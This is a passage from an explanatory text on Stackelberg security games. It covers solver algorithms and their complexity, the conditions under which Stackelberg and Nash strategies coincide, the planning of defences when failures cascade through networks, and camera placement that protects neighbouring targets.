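The last stage divides the remaining 0.067 of the guard's time among the three targets in the ratio 1/10 : 1/6 : 1/4. The defender's expected loss is then 3.87, compared with 5 for the best plan considered earlier. Over 31 days, the guard would spend about 19 at the first target, 11 at the second and one at the third.

No plan can do better. To hold all three targets down to *x*, the defender needs (1 − *x*/10) + (1 − *x*/6) + (1 − *x*/4) guards, which equals one guard when *x* = 120/31, or about 3.87. A fourth target worth 3 would make no difference, because the attacker would not choose it even if it were never guarded.

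The fifth step matters in another of Korzhyk and colleagues' games, which has four targets and, in this version, two guards.

| Target | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Attacker, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | −2 | −3 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Target 2 gives the attacker 3 even when it is always covered, so *x* cannot fall below 3. Holding the attacker to 3 takes full coverage at target 2 and coverage of 2/3 at target 1, which leaves a third of a guard's time unused. The attacker is indifferent between targets 1 and 2 and strikes target 1, as the defender prefers, so the defender gets 9.67. If the defender used the spare time to cover target 1 fully, the attacker would get only 2 there and would strike target 2 instead, reducing the defender's payoff to −2.

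ORIGAMI assumes that coverage helps the defender but otherwise does not use the defender's payoffs. It minimises the attacker's best achievable payoff, as though the game were zero-sum, while avoiding surplus coverage that would remove a target from the attack set. A defender with freely assignable guards therefore needs good estimates of the attacker's payoffs, but the exact sizes of its own losses do not affect the plan.

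### Running times in 2009

The fastest earlier method was DOBSS, which *Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) presented for games with several possible types of attacker. The ARMOR system at Los Angeles International Airport was based on it. DOBSS solves a single mixed-integer program instead of a series of linear programs, which its developers considered an advantage, but the program has an unknown for every roster.

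Kiekintveld and colleagues compared it with their own methods on a computer with 2 gigabytes of memory. ERASER-C is a version of ERASER that allows for schedules and different types of resource.

| Game | Size | DOBSS | Methods using coverage probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random payoffs | 20 targets, 5 resources | 4.68 minutes | 0.002 seconds (ERASER) |
| Airport dog patrols | 8 terminals, 6 dog teams | 0.94 seconds | 0.23 seconds (ERASER) |
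| Air marshals, small | about 6,000 defender actions | 4.74 seconds | 0.09 seconds (ERASER-C) |
| Air marshals, large | about 85,000 defender actions | out of memory after 435.6 seconds | 1.57 seconds (ERASER-C) |
| Random payoffs | 3,000 targets, 25 resources | too large | 13.3 minutes (ERASER), seconds (ORIGAMI) |
| Random payoffs, single run | 1,000,000 targets, 10,000 resources | too large | 1.51 hours (ORIGAMI) |

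The air marshal games combined real flight schedules with made-up payoffs. Computers and optimisation software have improved since, so the absolute times are only of historical interest. But the pattern will persist, because the game with 3,000 targets has more than 10⁶⁰ rosters, too many for any computer to list. DOBSS was also solving a more general problem, since it accepts any payoff table, including one in which attacks spread. The newer methods are faster mostly because they assume more about the game.

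### Hard games with independent payoffs

Target independence simplifies the payoffs, but the best defence can still be hard to find. The defender needs coverage probabilities that real rosters can produce, and schedules can make these hard to identify.

In Sinha and colleagues' game with schedules, each guard has two schedules, which between them include all four targets. If each guard uses each schedule half the time, every target appears to get 0.5 from the first guard and 0.5 from the second, for a coverage probability of 1. But the two guards always overlap at one target, so another is always uncovered. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr use this arrangement to show that a program like ERASER can return coverage that no mixture of rosters produces. Such a program still gives an upper limit on what the defender can achieve, because it allows every real plan along with some impossible ones. *Practical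 Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games* (2017) solves a program of this kind as a first step. In Kiekintveld and colleagues' tests on realistic air marshal data, simple rules of thumb produced rosters that came close to the coverage ERASER-C computed.

Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr then worked out which cases are hard for any method. "Polynomial" in the table means that a polynomial-time algorithm exists.

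| Targets per schedule | Identical resources | Different types of resource |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | polynomial | polynomial |
| 2, each pairing an outbound with a return flight | polynomial | NP-hard |
| 2, any pairs | polynomial | NP-hard |
| 3 or more | NP-hard | NP-hard |

All these games satisfy target independence, and the hardness results hold even if the games are zero-sum. The second row describes the air marshals' problem in its simplest form. The problem becomes NP-hard once marshals differ in which trips they can take, for instance because they are based in different cities.

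The proof for schedules of three targets uses very simple payoffs, which shows that the difficulty lies in fitting the schedules together. It starts from a known NP-hard puzzle. The puzzle is to decide whether, given a collection of items and a list of permitted groups of three, some of the groups together include every item exactly once. In the corresponding security game, each item is a target, each group is a schedule, and the defender has one guard for every three items. The defender gets 1 if the attacked target is covered and 0 if not, and the attacker gets the opposite. The defender can secure a payoff of 1 only by covering every target all the time, which is possible only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for solving the game would therefore also solve the puzzle.

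The case of identical resources and arbitrary pairs is more surprising because it is solvable even though the compact program can fail. Suppose six flights fall into two groups of three, and a marshal can fly any two flights in the same group. Three marshals can cover at most five flights at once, but the compact program appears to cover all six flights by using each of the six pairs half the time.

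Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr solve this case by returning to the linear programs with an unknown for every roster. Every linear program has a *dual*, a second linear program with the same optimal value in which unknowns and constraints swap roles. Here the dual has only *n* + 1 unknowns for *n* targets, but a constraint for every roster. A computer can start with a few of these constraints, solve the reduced problem, add a constraint that the solution violates, and repeat until it violates none. Finding the most violated constraint means giving each target a weight and finding the roster that covers the greatest total weight. When each schedule is a pair of targets, a matching algorithm can do this quickly.

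### Xu's equivalence

Xu proved that this search for the heaviest roster determines how hard security games are to solve in general. Suppose the set of rosters the defender can use is fixed, and the payoffs can take any values that satisfy target independence and make coverage help the defender and harm the attacker. The strong Stackelberg equilibrium of all such games can be found in polynomial time if and only if a roster that covers the greatest total weight can be found in polynomial time for any non-negative target weights. This second problem is linear optimisation over the defender's feasible allocations. The same equivalence holds for zero-sum games and for finding the Nash equilibrium that is best or worst for the defender.

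In a zero-sum game, a fast way to find the heaviest roster is enough to compute the best defence. If the attacker randomises among targets, the value to the defender of covering a target is the probability of an attack there multiplied by the benefit of stopping it. With these values as weights, the heaviest roster is the defender's best response. The dual linear program minimises the value of this best response over the attack probabilities, with one constraint for each roster. Finding the best response checks all these constraints at once, so if it can be found quickly, the program can be solved efficiently.

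The reverse direction is less obvious, since solving a game might be easier than finding the heaviest roster for arbitrary weights. Xu's proof uses games to test whether a given list of coverage probabilities is achievable. An attack on a target with desired coverage *x* above zero gives the defender 1/*x* if the target is covered and 0 if it is not. Coverage of exactly *x* then yields an expected payoff of *x* × 1/*x* = 1. The defender can therefore secure at least 1 in this game exactly when some mixture of rosters achieves the desired coverage or more at every target.

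In the game with two overlapping guards, for example, the desired coverage is 1 at every target, so the defender receives 1 for a covered target and 0 for an uncovered one. The two guards always cover exactly three of the four targets, so the defender can secure at most 0.75, and the desired coverage is impossible. A classical theorem by Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver completes the proof by turning a fast test of this kind into a fast method for linear optimisation.

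The equivalence lets a planner judge the difficulty of a game from the rosters alone.

| Possible rosters | Finding the heaviest one | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Any *m* targets, as with airport checkpoints | take the *m* largest weights | polynomial |
| One target per guard, with limits on who can go where | matching guards to targets | polynomial |
| Boats moving between positions over time | minimum-cost flow | polynomial |
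| Air marshals' tours of three or more flights | maximum coverage | NP-hard |
| Passenger screening with several scarce tools per team | packing | NP-hard |

The result concerns all payoffs for a given set of rosters, so a particular game can still be easy to solve. Xu gives an example in which the targets are roads joining every pair of towns, and a guard in a town covers all the roads that meet there. Finding the heaviest roster is NP-hard when the roads have arbitrary weights. But if all roads are worth the same, the best defence, by symmetry, is to choose the towns at random.

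Xu's theorem also covers only a single attack and leaves open the case of several simultaneous attacks. It depends on expected payoffs being linear in coverage, so it does not apply to games in which the attacker chooses a path through a network and the defender tries to intercept the attacker.

### When Stackelberg and Nash strategies coincide

Korzhyk and colleagues argue that a defender often does not need to know whether the attacker can observe the coverage probabilities, and target independence also helps explain why.

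The defender's Nash strategies are exactly the plans that minimise the attacker's best payoff. This is a familiar property of zero-sum games, but it holds here even though most security games are not zero-sum. Under target independence, the value to the defender of extra coverage at a target is the probability of an attack there multiplied by the defender's benefit from covering it. Replacing the defender's payoffs with the negatives of the attacker's makes the game zero-sum. This changes the benefit from covering each target, but adjusting the attack probabilities in proportion restores the defender's original incentives. The same defender strategies are therefore in equilibrium in both games.

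The second part shows that the best commitment also minimises the attacker's best payoff. Suppose it did not. The defender could start with a plan that minimises that payoff and remove a little coverage from the targets in the original attack set, until each gives the attacker slightly more than the minimum. The attacker would still choose among those targets, all of which would have more coverage than under the original commitment. The defender would then be better off, so the original commitment could not have been the best.

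This argument requires that the defender can remove coverage from one target without affecting others. It always works when each guard covers a single target, as at Los Angeles airport, but can fail when a guard must cover a whole schedule. Take the game above in which target 2 gives the attacker 3 even when covered, but with only one guard, who must cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. A defender who can commit uses each schedule half the time. The attacker then expects 3.5 from either target 1 or target 2 and strikes target 1, which gives the defender 9.5. If the attacker cannot observe the plan, this is no longer an equilibrium. Because the attacker never strikes target 3 or 4, the defender gains by guarding targets 1 and 2 all the time. The attacker's best response is then to strike target 2, which gives the defender −2.

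If the guard could cover target 2 alone, the conflict would disappear. The defender could cover both targets two-thirds of the time and only target 2 the rest of the time. This plan would limit the attacker's payoff to 3 and give the defender 9.67, and it would be both a Stackelberg and a Nash strategy.

Air marshals cannot easily cover only part of a tour. A marshal could travel as an ordinary passenger on one leg, but Korzhyk and colleagues point out that the attacker would have to believe the marshal would not intervene in a hijacking. They measured how often a Stackelberg strategy fails to be a Nash strategy by generating 1,000 random ten-target games for each of many combinations of guards and schedules. With a single attack and schedules of two or three targets, this happened in fewer than 6% of games. The share fell to zero as the number of available schedules increased, which is encouraging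 for air marshals because they have many possible tours.

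## Cascading failures and how independence can be recovered

When damage can spread between targets, the defender's expected loss may depend on which targets are covered together, and the fast methods for independent targets no longer apply. Letchford and Vorobeychik found that these methods can be used again if protection at the other targets does nothing to stop damage spreading from the one attacked. The defender can then calculate in advance the total loss from a successful attack on each target, including damage elsewhere, and solve the game as though the targets were unconnected.

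### From intrinsic worth to effective value

A target's *intrinsic worth*, *w*(*t*), is the loss if that target is compromised and nothing else suffers. Suppose the attacker strikes target *t* under allocation *s*. For each target *t′*, including *t* itself, let *z*(*t′* | *t*, *s*) be the probability that it fails as a result. The defender's expected loss is a sum over all targets:

expected loss = Σ *w*(*t′*) × *z*(*t′* | *t*, *s*).

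The formula assumes that the attacker strikes only one target and that the total loss is the sum of the losses at each target that fails. It would not suit two bridges that back each other up if one attack could bring down both.

The difficulty lies in *s*, which lists the configuration of every target. With 100 targets and two configurations for each, there are about 10³⁰ allocations, and the probabilities could be different under each one. Letchford and Vorobeychik's Assumption 1, the *spread assumption*, removes this dependence. For all targets *t* and *t′*,

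*z*(*t′* | *t*, *s*) = *z*(*t′* | *t*, *s*(*t*)).

The chance that an attack on *t* affects *t′* then depends only on the configuration at *t*. The expected loss therefore depends only on the attacked target and its configuration, which is target independence. The same argument works for the attacker, even if the attacker values the targets differently from the defender.

Under target independence, damage can still spread from any target to any other. The configuration at the attacked target can limit the spread, for example by filtering a computer's outgoing traffic. But if an attack that started elsewhere could pass through the same computer, the filter would also reduce the damage from attacks on other targets, which would violate target independence.

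In the simplest case, protection affects only whether a direct attack succeeds. Each target then has an *effective value*, the expected total loss from a successful attack on it, including losses at other targets. The expected loss from an attack is this value multiplied by the probability that the attack succeeds.

In the game with one guard and targets worth 10, 6 and 4, suppose that a successful attack on target 3 spreads to target 1 with probability 0.5, even if the guard is at target 1. The effective value of target 3 is then 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, and the other two values don't change. The best plan for independent targets worth 10, 6 and 9 covers them with probabilities 0.471, 0.118 and 0.412, for an expected loss of 5.29. Without the link, the best plan covers target 3 only 3% of the time.

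The two players' effective values can differ greatly. *Strategic Analysis of Complex Security Scenarios* (Vorobeychik, 2012) gives the example of a car manufacturer with a supply chain of seven items, in which each link passes on a fault with probability 0.5. Only the two finished cars have intrinsic worth to the manufacturer, but the parts have effective value because a faulty part can spoil a car. If the attacker values all seven items equally, the best plan inspects only the two items that matter least to the manufacturer, because faults there do the most damage by the attacker's valuation and the attacker will therefore target them.

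### A linear program with costs and accidents

Letchford and Vorobeychik adapt the method of solving one linear program per target. Instead of a fixed number of guards, their defender pays for protection. The defender also faces accidents as well as attacks. Their model uses these quantities:

- *q*(*o*, *t*) is the probability that the defender chooses configuration *o* at target *t*.
- *k*(*o*, *t*) is the cost of that configuration.
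- *D*(*o*, *t*) and *A*(*o*, *t*) are the defender's and attacker's expected payoffs if target *t* is hit under configuration *o*, including the effects of any spread.
- *r* is the probability that a failure comes from an attack and not an accident.
- *g*(*t*) is the probability that an accident, if there is one, starts at target *t*.

For each target *t\**, a linear program chooses the probabilities *q* to maximise

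*r* × Σₒ *D*(*o*, *t\**) *q*(*o*, *t\**) + (1 − *r*) × Σₜ *g*(*t*) Σₒ *D*(*o*, *t*) *q*(*o*, *t*) − Σₜ Σₒ *k*(*o*, *t*) *q*(*o*, *t*)

subject to two conditions:

1. At each target, the probabilities of the configurations are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.
2. For every target *t*, Σₒ *A*(*o*, *t*) *q*(*o*, *t*) ≤ Σₒ *A*(*o*, *t\**) *q*(*o*, *t\**).

The objective combines the payoff from an attack on *t\**, the payoff from accidents and the cost of protection. The second condition makes *t\** a best response for the attacker. As before, the defender solves one program per target and keeps the best solution.

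Charging for protection also avoids the problem of turning probabilities back into rosters. Letchford and Vorobeychik (2012) point out in *Computing Optimal Security Strategies in Networked Domains* that the defender can draw each target's configuration separately because there is no daily limit on guards to enforce. A cap on expected spending would only add another linear constraint.

In the three-target game, the defender's best plan depends on the price of coverage. Suppose the effective values are 10, 6 and 9, there are no accidents, and the defender can cover any number of targets at a fixed price for each. Lowering the attacker's expected gain by 1 at all three targets takes 1/10 + 1/6 + 1/9 = 0.378 of extra coverage, which is worth buying only if the price is below 1/0.378, or 2.65. Lowering it by 1 at only targets 1 and 3 takes 0.211, which is worth buying up to a price of 4.74.

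| Price of covering a target | Coverage of targets 1, 2, 3 | Attacker's expected gain | Defender's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 2.65 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | rises to 7.94 |
| 2.65 to 4.74 | 0.4, 0, 0.33 | 6 | rises from 1.94 to 3.47 |
| 4.74 to 10 | 0.1, 0, 0 | 9 | rises from 0.47 to 1 |
| above 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 0 |

Accidents can justify protecting a target that no attacker would choose. At a price of 3, the defender in the table leaves target 2 uncovered. But if nine failures in ten are accidents and 60% of accidents start at target 2, covering it saves 0.9 × 0.6 × 6 = 3.24, more than the price. The program uses the same payoffs for accidents as for attacks. This treats protection as equally effective against both, which is reasonable for a sprinkler system but not for a guard.

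In Letchford and Vorobeychik's experiments, defenders who prepared for an attacker when all failures were accidental did noticeably worse than they would have with the best plan, especially when protection was moderately priced. Giving the defender a third configuration helped considerably. In one version, it stopped half of all attacks at an eighth of the cost of full protection.

### How failures cascade through a network

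The linear program works with any method of estimating how far damage spreads. Letchford and Vorobeychik use the *independent cascade* model, which researchers use mainly to study how products and diseases spread. *Exact Computation of Influence Spread by Binary Decision Diagrams* (2017) traces the model to work by Goldberg, Libai and Muller. The targets form a network in which a link from *t* to *t′* means that *t′* depends on *t*. When a target fails, the failure has one chance to spread along each outgoing link, with a fixed probability for that link. Each target that fails as a result can spread the failure in the same way, and failed targets do not recover.

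An equivalent procedure is to randomly choose, before the attack, which links would transmit a failure and delete the rest. Everything that can still be reached from the attacked target then fails.

Other models represent dependence differently. For example, *Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes* (2025) uses weighted links to represent influence between assets, and the game continues as the attacker compromises more of them.

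#### Exact values on trees

In a tree, exactly one path joins any two targets, so the probability that a failure travels between them is the product of the probabilities along that path. Repeating this calculation for every starting target would take quadratic time in the number of targets, but Letchford and Vorobeychik's algorithm computes all the effective values in linear time.

Let *L*(*t* → *t′*) be the expected loss from a failure crossing the link from *t* to its neighbour *t′*, including losses beyond *t′*. It equals the link's probability multiplied by the sum of the worth of *t′* and the losses *L*(*t′* → *t″*) for every neighbour *t″* of *t′* except *t*. A target's effective value is its own worth plus the losses across all its links.

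The algorithm picks any target as the root and works through the tree twice. For example, suppose three targets worth 10, 6 and 4 are linked in a row, failures cross each link in either direction with probability 0.5, and the first target is the root.

1. Working up towards the root, the loss across the link from target 2 to target 3 is 0.5 × 4 = 2. Across the link from target 1 to target 2, it is 0.5 × (6 + 2) = 4.
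2. Working back down, the loss from target 2 to target 1 is 0.5 × 10 = 5, and from target 3 to target 2 it is 0.5 × (6 + 5) = 5.5.

The effective values are therefore 10 + 4 = 14, 6 + 5 + 2 = 13 and 4 + 5.5 = 9.5. Each link needs only two calculations, however large the tree. The algorithm stores a running total for each target and subtracts one neighbour's contribution when necessary, so that even at a target with many neighbours it doesn't have to add up all the others again.

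#### Simulation on other networks

When a network contains loops, a failure can reach a target by more than one route. Suppose a failure at A can reach D through B or through C, and each link transmits it with probability 0.5. Each route works with probability 0.25, but D fails with probability 1 − 0.75² = 0.4375, which is less than the sum of 0.5 because both routes sometimes work at once. In larger networks, routes also share links, and the number of combinations of working and failed links to consider doubles with every extra link.

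Computing exact values for such networks is *#P-hard*, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. *Highly Scalable Influence Maximization* (2026) proves this even for cascades that stop after three steps. Exact computation is easy on some networks besides trees. *Linear-Time Exact Computation of Influence Spread on Bounded-Pathwidth Graphs* (2026) gives an exact method for networks with bounded pathwidth, a measure of how narrow a network is.

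The usual alternative is for the defender to simulate many random cascades from each target and average the losses. With 10,000 runs, the standard error of the estimated probability that a particular target fails is at most 0.005, according to *Fast and Scalable Influence Estimation in the Independent Cascade Model* (2026). The error in the total loss can be larger because cascades vary in size. Halving either error takes four times as many runs.

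When links transmit failures equally in both directions, Letchford and Vorobeychik save time by deciding at the start of each run which links will transmit them. This divides the network into connected groups. An attack on any member brings down its whole group, so they need to calculate the loss only once per group.

Vorobeychik proved that in a zero-sum game, if every one of these estimated payoffs is within *ε* of the truth, the resulting plan is within 2*ε* of the best one. In other games, sampling errors can change which target the attacker appears to prefer. In Vorobeychik's example, the attacker gains the same from two targets whether or not they are covered. The defender loses *K* if the first is attacked while uncovered, loses nothing from any other attack, and pays *K*/2 to cover either target. Since the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, the best plan is to cover nothing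 and lose nothing. Any error that makes the first target look slightly more attractive leads the defender to spend *K*/2 on covering it. More simulation does not solve this, because even a tiny error breaks the tie.

### How much a defender can lose by ignoring the links

Letchford and Vorobeychik proved that a defender who wrongly treats targets as unconnected can do worse than the best plan by a factor proportional to the number of targets, *n*. The proof uses a star-shaped network with one hub and *n* − 1 outer targets. Each target is intrinsically worth 1 and costs 2 to cover, and a failure at the hub always spreads to all the others.

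A defender who ignores the links won't pay 2 to protect a target worth 1, and so covers nothing. The attacker strikes the hub, and the defender loses *n*. A defender who accounts for the links covers the hub for 2 and loses at most one outer target, for a total of 3. With 100 targets, the totals are 100 and 3. Covering the hub only 99% of the time lowers the second total to 2.98, because coverage then costs 1.98 and the attacker still expects to gain only 1 from any target.

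This result depends on the attacker choosing the target. If failures started at a random target, the hub would fail first with probability 1/*n*, and the expected loss with no protection would be just under 2, so covering the hub for 2 would not be worthwhile.

### Experiments on larger networks

Letchford and Vorobeychik tested their method on two kinds of random network with 100 targets. In *Erdős–Rényi* networks, every possible link is equally likely. *Preferential attachment* networks grow one target at a time, and new targets are more likely to link to those that already have many links, which produces a few large hubs. They averaged the results over 100 networks of each kind. Each target had a random worth between 0 and 1, and links usually transmitted failures with probability 0.5. The defender could either leave a target unprotected or pay a fixed price to stop every direct attack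 on it.

They estimated the effective values for each network from 10,000 simulated cascades, though the resulting plans stopped improving after about 1,000.

They also solved a game on a map of the internet with 6,474 targets and 13,233 links. Each target was an autonomous system, one of the internet's separately managed networks. With two configurations per target, this game has more than 10¹⁹⁰⁰ allocations. Simulation and linear programming together took less than an hour.

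#### Comparison with simpler rules

On Erdős–Rényi networks, plans that accounted for the links led to much lower losses than plans that treated the targets as independent. The method also did much better than a rule from vaccination research that protects the targets with the most links until the money runs out.

The networked-domains version compares more rules on the internet map, giving each the same budget as the best plan and averaging over ten random assignments of worth to the targets. When protection was expensive, the rule based on links did poorly, partly because it ignored what the targets were worth. Ranking targets by their effective value to the attacker and fully protecting those at the top did just as badly. But a version of this ranking rule that could protect targets part of the time came within about 4% of the best plan.

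This suggests that effective values are useful only if the defender also randomises. Fully protecting the top targets leaves the next one on the list unprotected, so the attacker moves there.

#### The price of protection

As the price of protection rose, the defender's spending first rose and then fell to zero. In an earlier version of the work, from 2011, Letchford and Vorobeychik report the turning points for networks averaging about two links per target. In Erdős–Rényi networks, the defender fully protected every target up to a price of about 0.01. Spending began to fall at a price of about 0.03 and reached zero at about 20, far more than any target's intrinsic worth of at most 1.

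In preferential attachment networks, spending fell once the price of coverage passed about 0.03 but rose again between 0.32 and 2.56. Letchford and Vorobeychik found a similar second peak in a network of payments between 66 banks. They attribute this to the defender giving up on minor targets first and then paying more and more to protect the hubs. Similarly, in the three-target table, spending drops whenever the defender gives up some coverage, then rises with the price of the remaining coverage.

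Effective values can also lead to surprising priorities. Vorobeychik studied a network of 18 US infrastructure sectors, linked according to government descriptions of how they depend on each other. When each sector's worth roughly reflected its economic importance, the best plan left both the defence industry and national monuments unprotected. When only the monuments had any worth, the best plan fully protected nearly every sector and cost much more, because the monuments depend directly or indirectly on almost everything else.

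#### Errors in the map

A defender may not know exactly which targets are connected. Letchford and Vorobeychik model this with an error rate *ε*. Each link on the defender's map is absent in reality with probability *ε*, and each pair of targets not linked on the map is linked in reality with probability *ε*. The defender can allow for these errors by multiplying the transmission probability by 1 − *ε* for pairs linked on the map and by *ε* for pairs not linked on it.

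On preferential attachment networks with an average of two links per target, an error rate of 1% greatly increased the defender's losses when links transmitted failures half the time, but made little difference when they transmitted one failure in ten.

In a network of 100 targets with an average of two links each, a 1% error rate removes about one real link and adds about 48 others, because the network has about 100 links but 4,850 unconnected pairs of targets. The higher losses therefore come partly from a more densely connected network, not just from poor planning. The model also assumes the attacker is equally uncertain about the map. An attacker who knew the true links could do more damage.

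#### Hubs and optimised defence

Earlier research had found that networks with large hubs are especially vulnerable to deliberate attacks. Letchford and Vorobeychik found almost no difference between preferential attachment and Erdős–Rényi networks until protection became very expensive. They attribute the discrepancy to earlier studies not letting a defender respond. A defender who can choose what to protect concentrates on the hubs, so the most damaging attacks are the least likely to succeed.

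They then varied how strongly new targets tended to link to well-connected ones. Networks became harder to defend as they came to resemble stars. In a star, every target is at most two links from every other, so an attack anywhere can spread widely and the targets' effective values are similar. This similarity made networks hard to defend because it left the defender with no small group of targets to concentrate on. These results all rely on the spread assumption, under which failures can pass through the hub even when it is protected.

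### When the spread assumption is reasonable

Letchford and Vorobeychik give two main arguments for the assumption. One is that network defences often face outwards, as in the example of the two servers, and do little to stop an intruder who is already inside. The other is that computers running the same software are likely to share the same flaws. In economics, Kunreuther and Heal had already made a similar assumption about airlines, which rarely screen bags transferred from other carriers.

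The other argument concerns connectivity, and is stronger because it does not depend on anyone neglecting internal security. If the attacker destroys a junction in a communications network, messages must take longer routes or cannot get through. Guards at the surviving junctions do not shorten those routes. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) makes a similar point about power grids, where losing critical transmission lines can cause cascading failures even if defences elsewhere are strong.

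In some later models, protection also has no direct effect on how failures spread. In *Mitigating Cascading Effects in Large Adversarial Graph Environments* (2024), protection determines which attacked nodes fail at first, and the cascade then depends only on those initial failures.

#### Internal barriers

The assumption is clearly wrong for vaccination, as Vorobeychik acknowledges. A vaccine protects a person whether the infection comes from a bioterrorist or a neighbour. Fire doors between buildings and firewalls between departments work the same way, and games in which an intruder moves through a network often give such inner defences a central role. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026), for instance, finds that defences near shared downstream resources are effective.

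An internal barrier violates the spread assumption only if the defender's allocation determines where the barrier is. Fire doors that the defender cannot change just lower the probability that a fire spreads. Power grid operators can stop a cascade by splitting the grid into separate islands, a problem that Liu, Clark and colleagues (2017) address in *A submodular optimization approach to controlled islanding under cascading failure*. The spread assumption can still hold if operators would split the grid the same way wherever the defender placed its guards, but it fails if the defender has to choose which substations get the necessary switches.

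This also limits the argument from weak internal defences. A company that has never secured its internal network may satisfy the assumption today, but a model that relies on the assumption cannot show which computers would be worth securing internally.

#### Three plans for three targets

The three-target game can be used to compare the cost of different mistakes. One guard protects targets worth 10, 6 and 4, and there may be a link that carries a successful attack from target 3 to target 1 with probability 0.5. Each plan is the best response to a different belief:

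- Plan A assumes that there is no link.
- Plan B assumes that there is a link and that a guard at target 1 cannot stop the spread.
- Plan C assumes that there is a link and that a guard at target 1 always stops the spread.

Under plan C, the defender loses 4 if an attack on target 3 succeeds, plus an expected 5 if the guard is at neither target 3 nor target 1. If there is only one guard, this means it is at target 2, so the expected loss is 4 × (1 − *c*₃) + 5 × *c*₂, where *c*₂ and *c*₃ are the coverage probabilities of targets 2 and 3. Setting this equal to the expected losses at the other two targets gives an expected loss of 13/2.9, or about 4.48. With more guards, the defender would need to know the joint distribution of coverage at targets 1 and 3.

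The table shows the defender's expected loss when the attacker knows the true situation and responds to the plan.

| Plan | Coverage of targets 1, 2, 3 | No link | Spread that a guard cannot stop | Spread that a guard can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.613, 0.355, 0.032 | **3.87** | 8.71 | 5.65 |
| B | 0.471, 0.118, 0.412 | 5.29 | **5.29** | 5.29 |
| C | 0.552, 0.253, 0.195 | 4.48 | 7.24 | **4.48** |

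The bold figures are the best possible in each situation. Ignoring a link that a guard cannot stop raises the loss by 65%, while using plan B when a guard could stop the spread raises it by only 18%.

Plan B loses 5.29 in every case because the most damaging attack is always on target 1 or 2, which the link does not affect. More generally, a defender in a zero-sum game who overestimates how far damage spreads never loses more than they predicted. But their plan may be unnecessarily cautious. For example, B loses 37% more than A if there is no link.

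A defender who is unsure can estimate how likely each mistake is. If a guard at target 1 sometimes fails to stop the spread, plan C beats plan B only when the guard succeeds more than about 71% of the time. If guards cannot stop the spread, plan A beats plan B only when the link transmits fewer than about 15% of successful attacks. These thresholds apply only to this game, but they show that even a weak link can matter when it leads from a low-value target to a high-value one.

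#### A costly case of caution

Wrongly making the spread assumption can hurt the defender much more when the defender pays for protection. Vorobeychik's example is another star, with a hub worth *n* and *n* outer targets worth nothing. Failures always spread in both directions, and covering a target costs 1. In reality, covering the hub protects it completely, so the defender can avoid all damage by paying 1.

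A defender who makes the spread assumption believes that an attack on any outer target would still destroy the hub. Full protection would mean covering all *n* + 1 targets, which costs more than the hub is worth, so the defender covers nothing and loses *n*. The loss is no greater than predicted, but the defender has missed a very cheap solution.

Vorobeychik's experiments also show that the effect of hubs depends on how well protection stops failures from spreading. A failure spread along a link to an unprotected target with probability 0.2, and protecting a target cost 0.5. He varied the probability of spread to a protected target from 0.2, where protection makes no difference, down to 0, where it stops the spread completely. Networks with large hubs did far worse at 0.2 than networks with more evenly distributed links, but they were highly resilient at 0 because protecting a few hubs broke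 the network into pieces. The performance of the more even networks changed little.

### Planning without the spread assumption

In *Securing interdependent assets*, Vorobeychik and Letchford (2015) call their 2012 model a "highly restricted special case" of a more general one. In the general model, the probability that a failure crosses a link can depend on the configurations at both ends, and the attacker may attack several targets. An exact linear program then needs a variable for every allocation, meaning every way of choosing a configuration for each target. With 50 targets and two configurations for each, that is about 10¹⁵ variables. The defender would also have to estimate the losses under each allocation.

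The defender's choices are also harder to make one at a time. Protecting one computer may achieve little until the computers around it are protected too. Vorobeychik therefore uses a local search:

1. Start with some allocation, such as full protection everywhere or none at all.
2. Find the attacker's best response, or a good approximation to it.
3. At each attacked target, switch to the configuration that gives the defender the best result if nothing else changes.
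4. At each of the other targets, reduce protection if that improves the result.
5. Repeat these steps, then start again from other allocations and keep the best result.

He compared this search with an exhaustive one on Erdős–Rényi networks of 10 to 20 targets, in which the attacker could strike one target and protection completely stopped the spread. Even without random restarts, the local search was much faster, and its results did not differ significantly from the best possible. Protecting the targets with the most links did significantly worse.

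The method is still far slower than linear programming under the spread assumption. With random restarts and an attacker who could strike many targets, one game with 50 targets took hours to solve. The search also considers only fixed allocations, which the attacker can predict. In the three-target game where a guard at target 1 stops the spread, the best fixed position gives a loss of 6, compared with 4.48 for plan C. Vorobeychik notes that the search could include randomised plans if the defender chose each probability from a short list of permitted values.

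## When guarding one target also protects its neighbours

Gan and colleagues use the term *protection externality* for the protection that a camera or patrol at one target also gives to nearby targets. In their model, the defender places *K* identical resources on *N* targets. The entry *a*(*i*, *j*) in a table is 1 if a resource at target *i* protects target *j*, and 0 otherwise. Every resource protects the target where it is placed, and one resource is enough to cover a target.

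Protection can be one-way. For example, a camera in a corridor may cover the door of a storeroom, while a camera inside the storeroom covers none of the corridor. A resource can also be placed somewhere nobody would attack, such as a rooftop, which the model treats as an extra target with no value to the attacker.

### Two cameras on a street grid

Suppose three streets running north to south cross three running east to west, and the nine junctions are equally valuable targets. A camera at a junction sees along both of its streets, so it covers five junctions. If the defender's two cameras share a street, they cover seven junctions between them. If they don't, they cover eight and miss only the junction where the two remaining streets cross.

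| How the defender draws the pair of positions | Chance of a camera at a given junction | Coverage probability of each junction |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly among pairs that share a street | 22% | 78% |
| Evenly among all 36 pairs | 22% | 83% |
| Evenly among pairs that do not share a street | 22% | 89% |

The third plan is the best possible, because no pair of cameras covers more than eight junctions. It halves the attacker's chance of success compared with the first plan, although both put a camera at each junction equally often. In the standard game, a target's coverage probability is the probability that a guard stands there. Here the defender also needs to know which positions are filled at the same time.

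### Which assumption fails

Payoffs in the street game still depend only on whether a camera covers the attacked junction, so target independence holds for lists of covered junctions.

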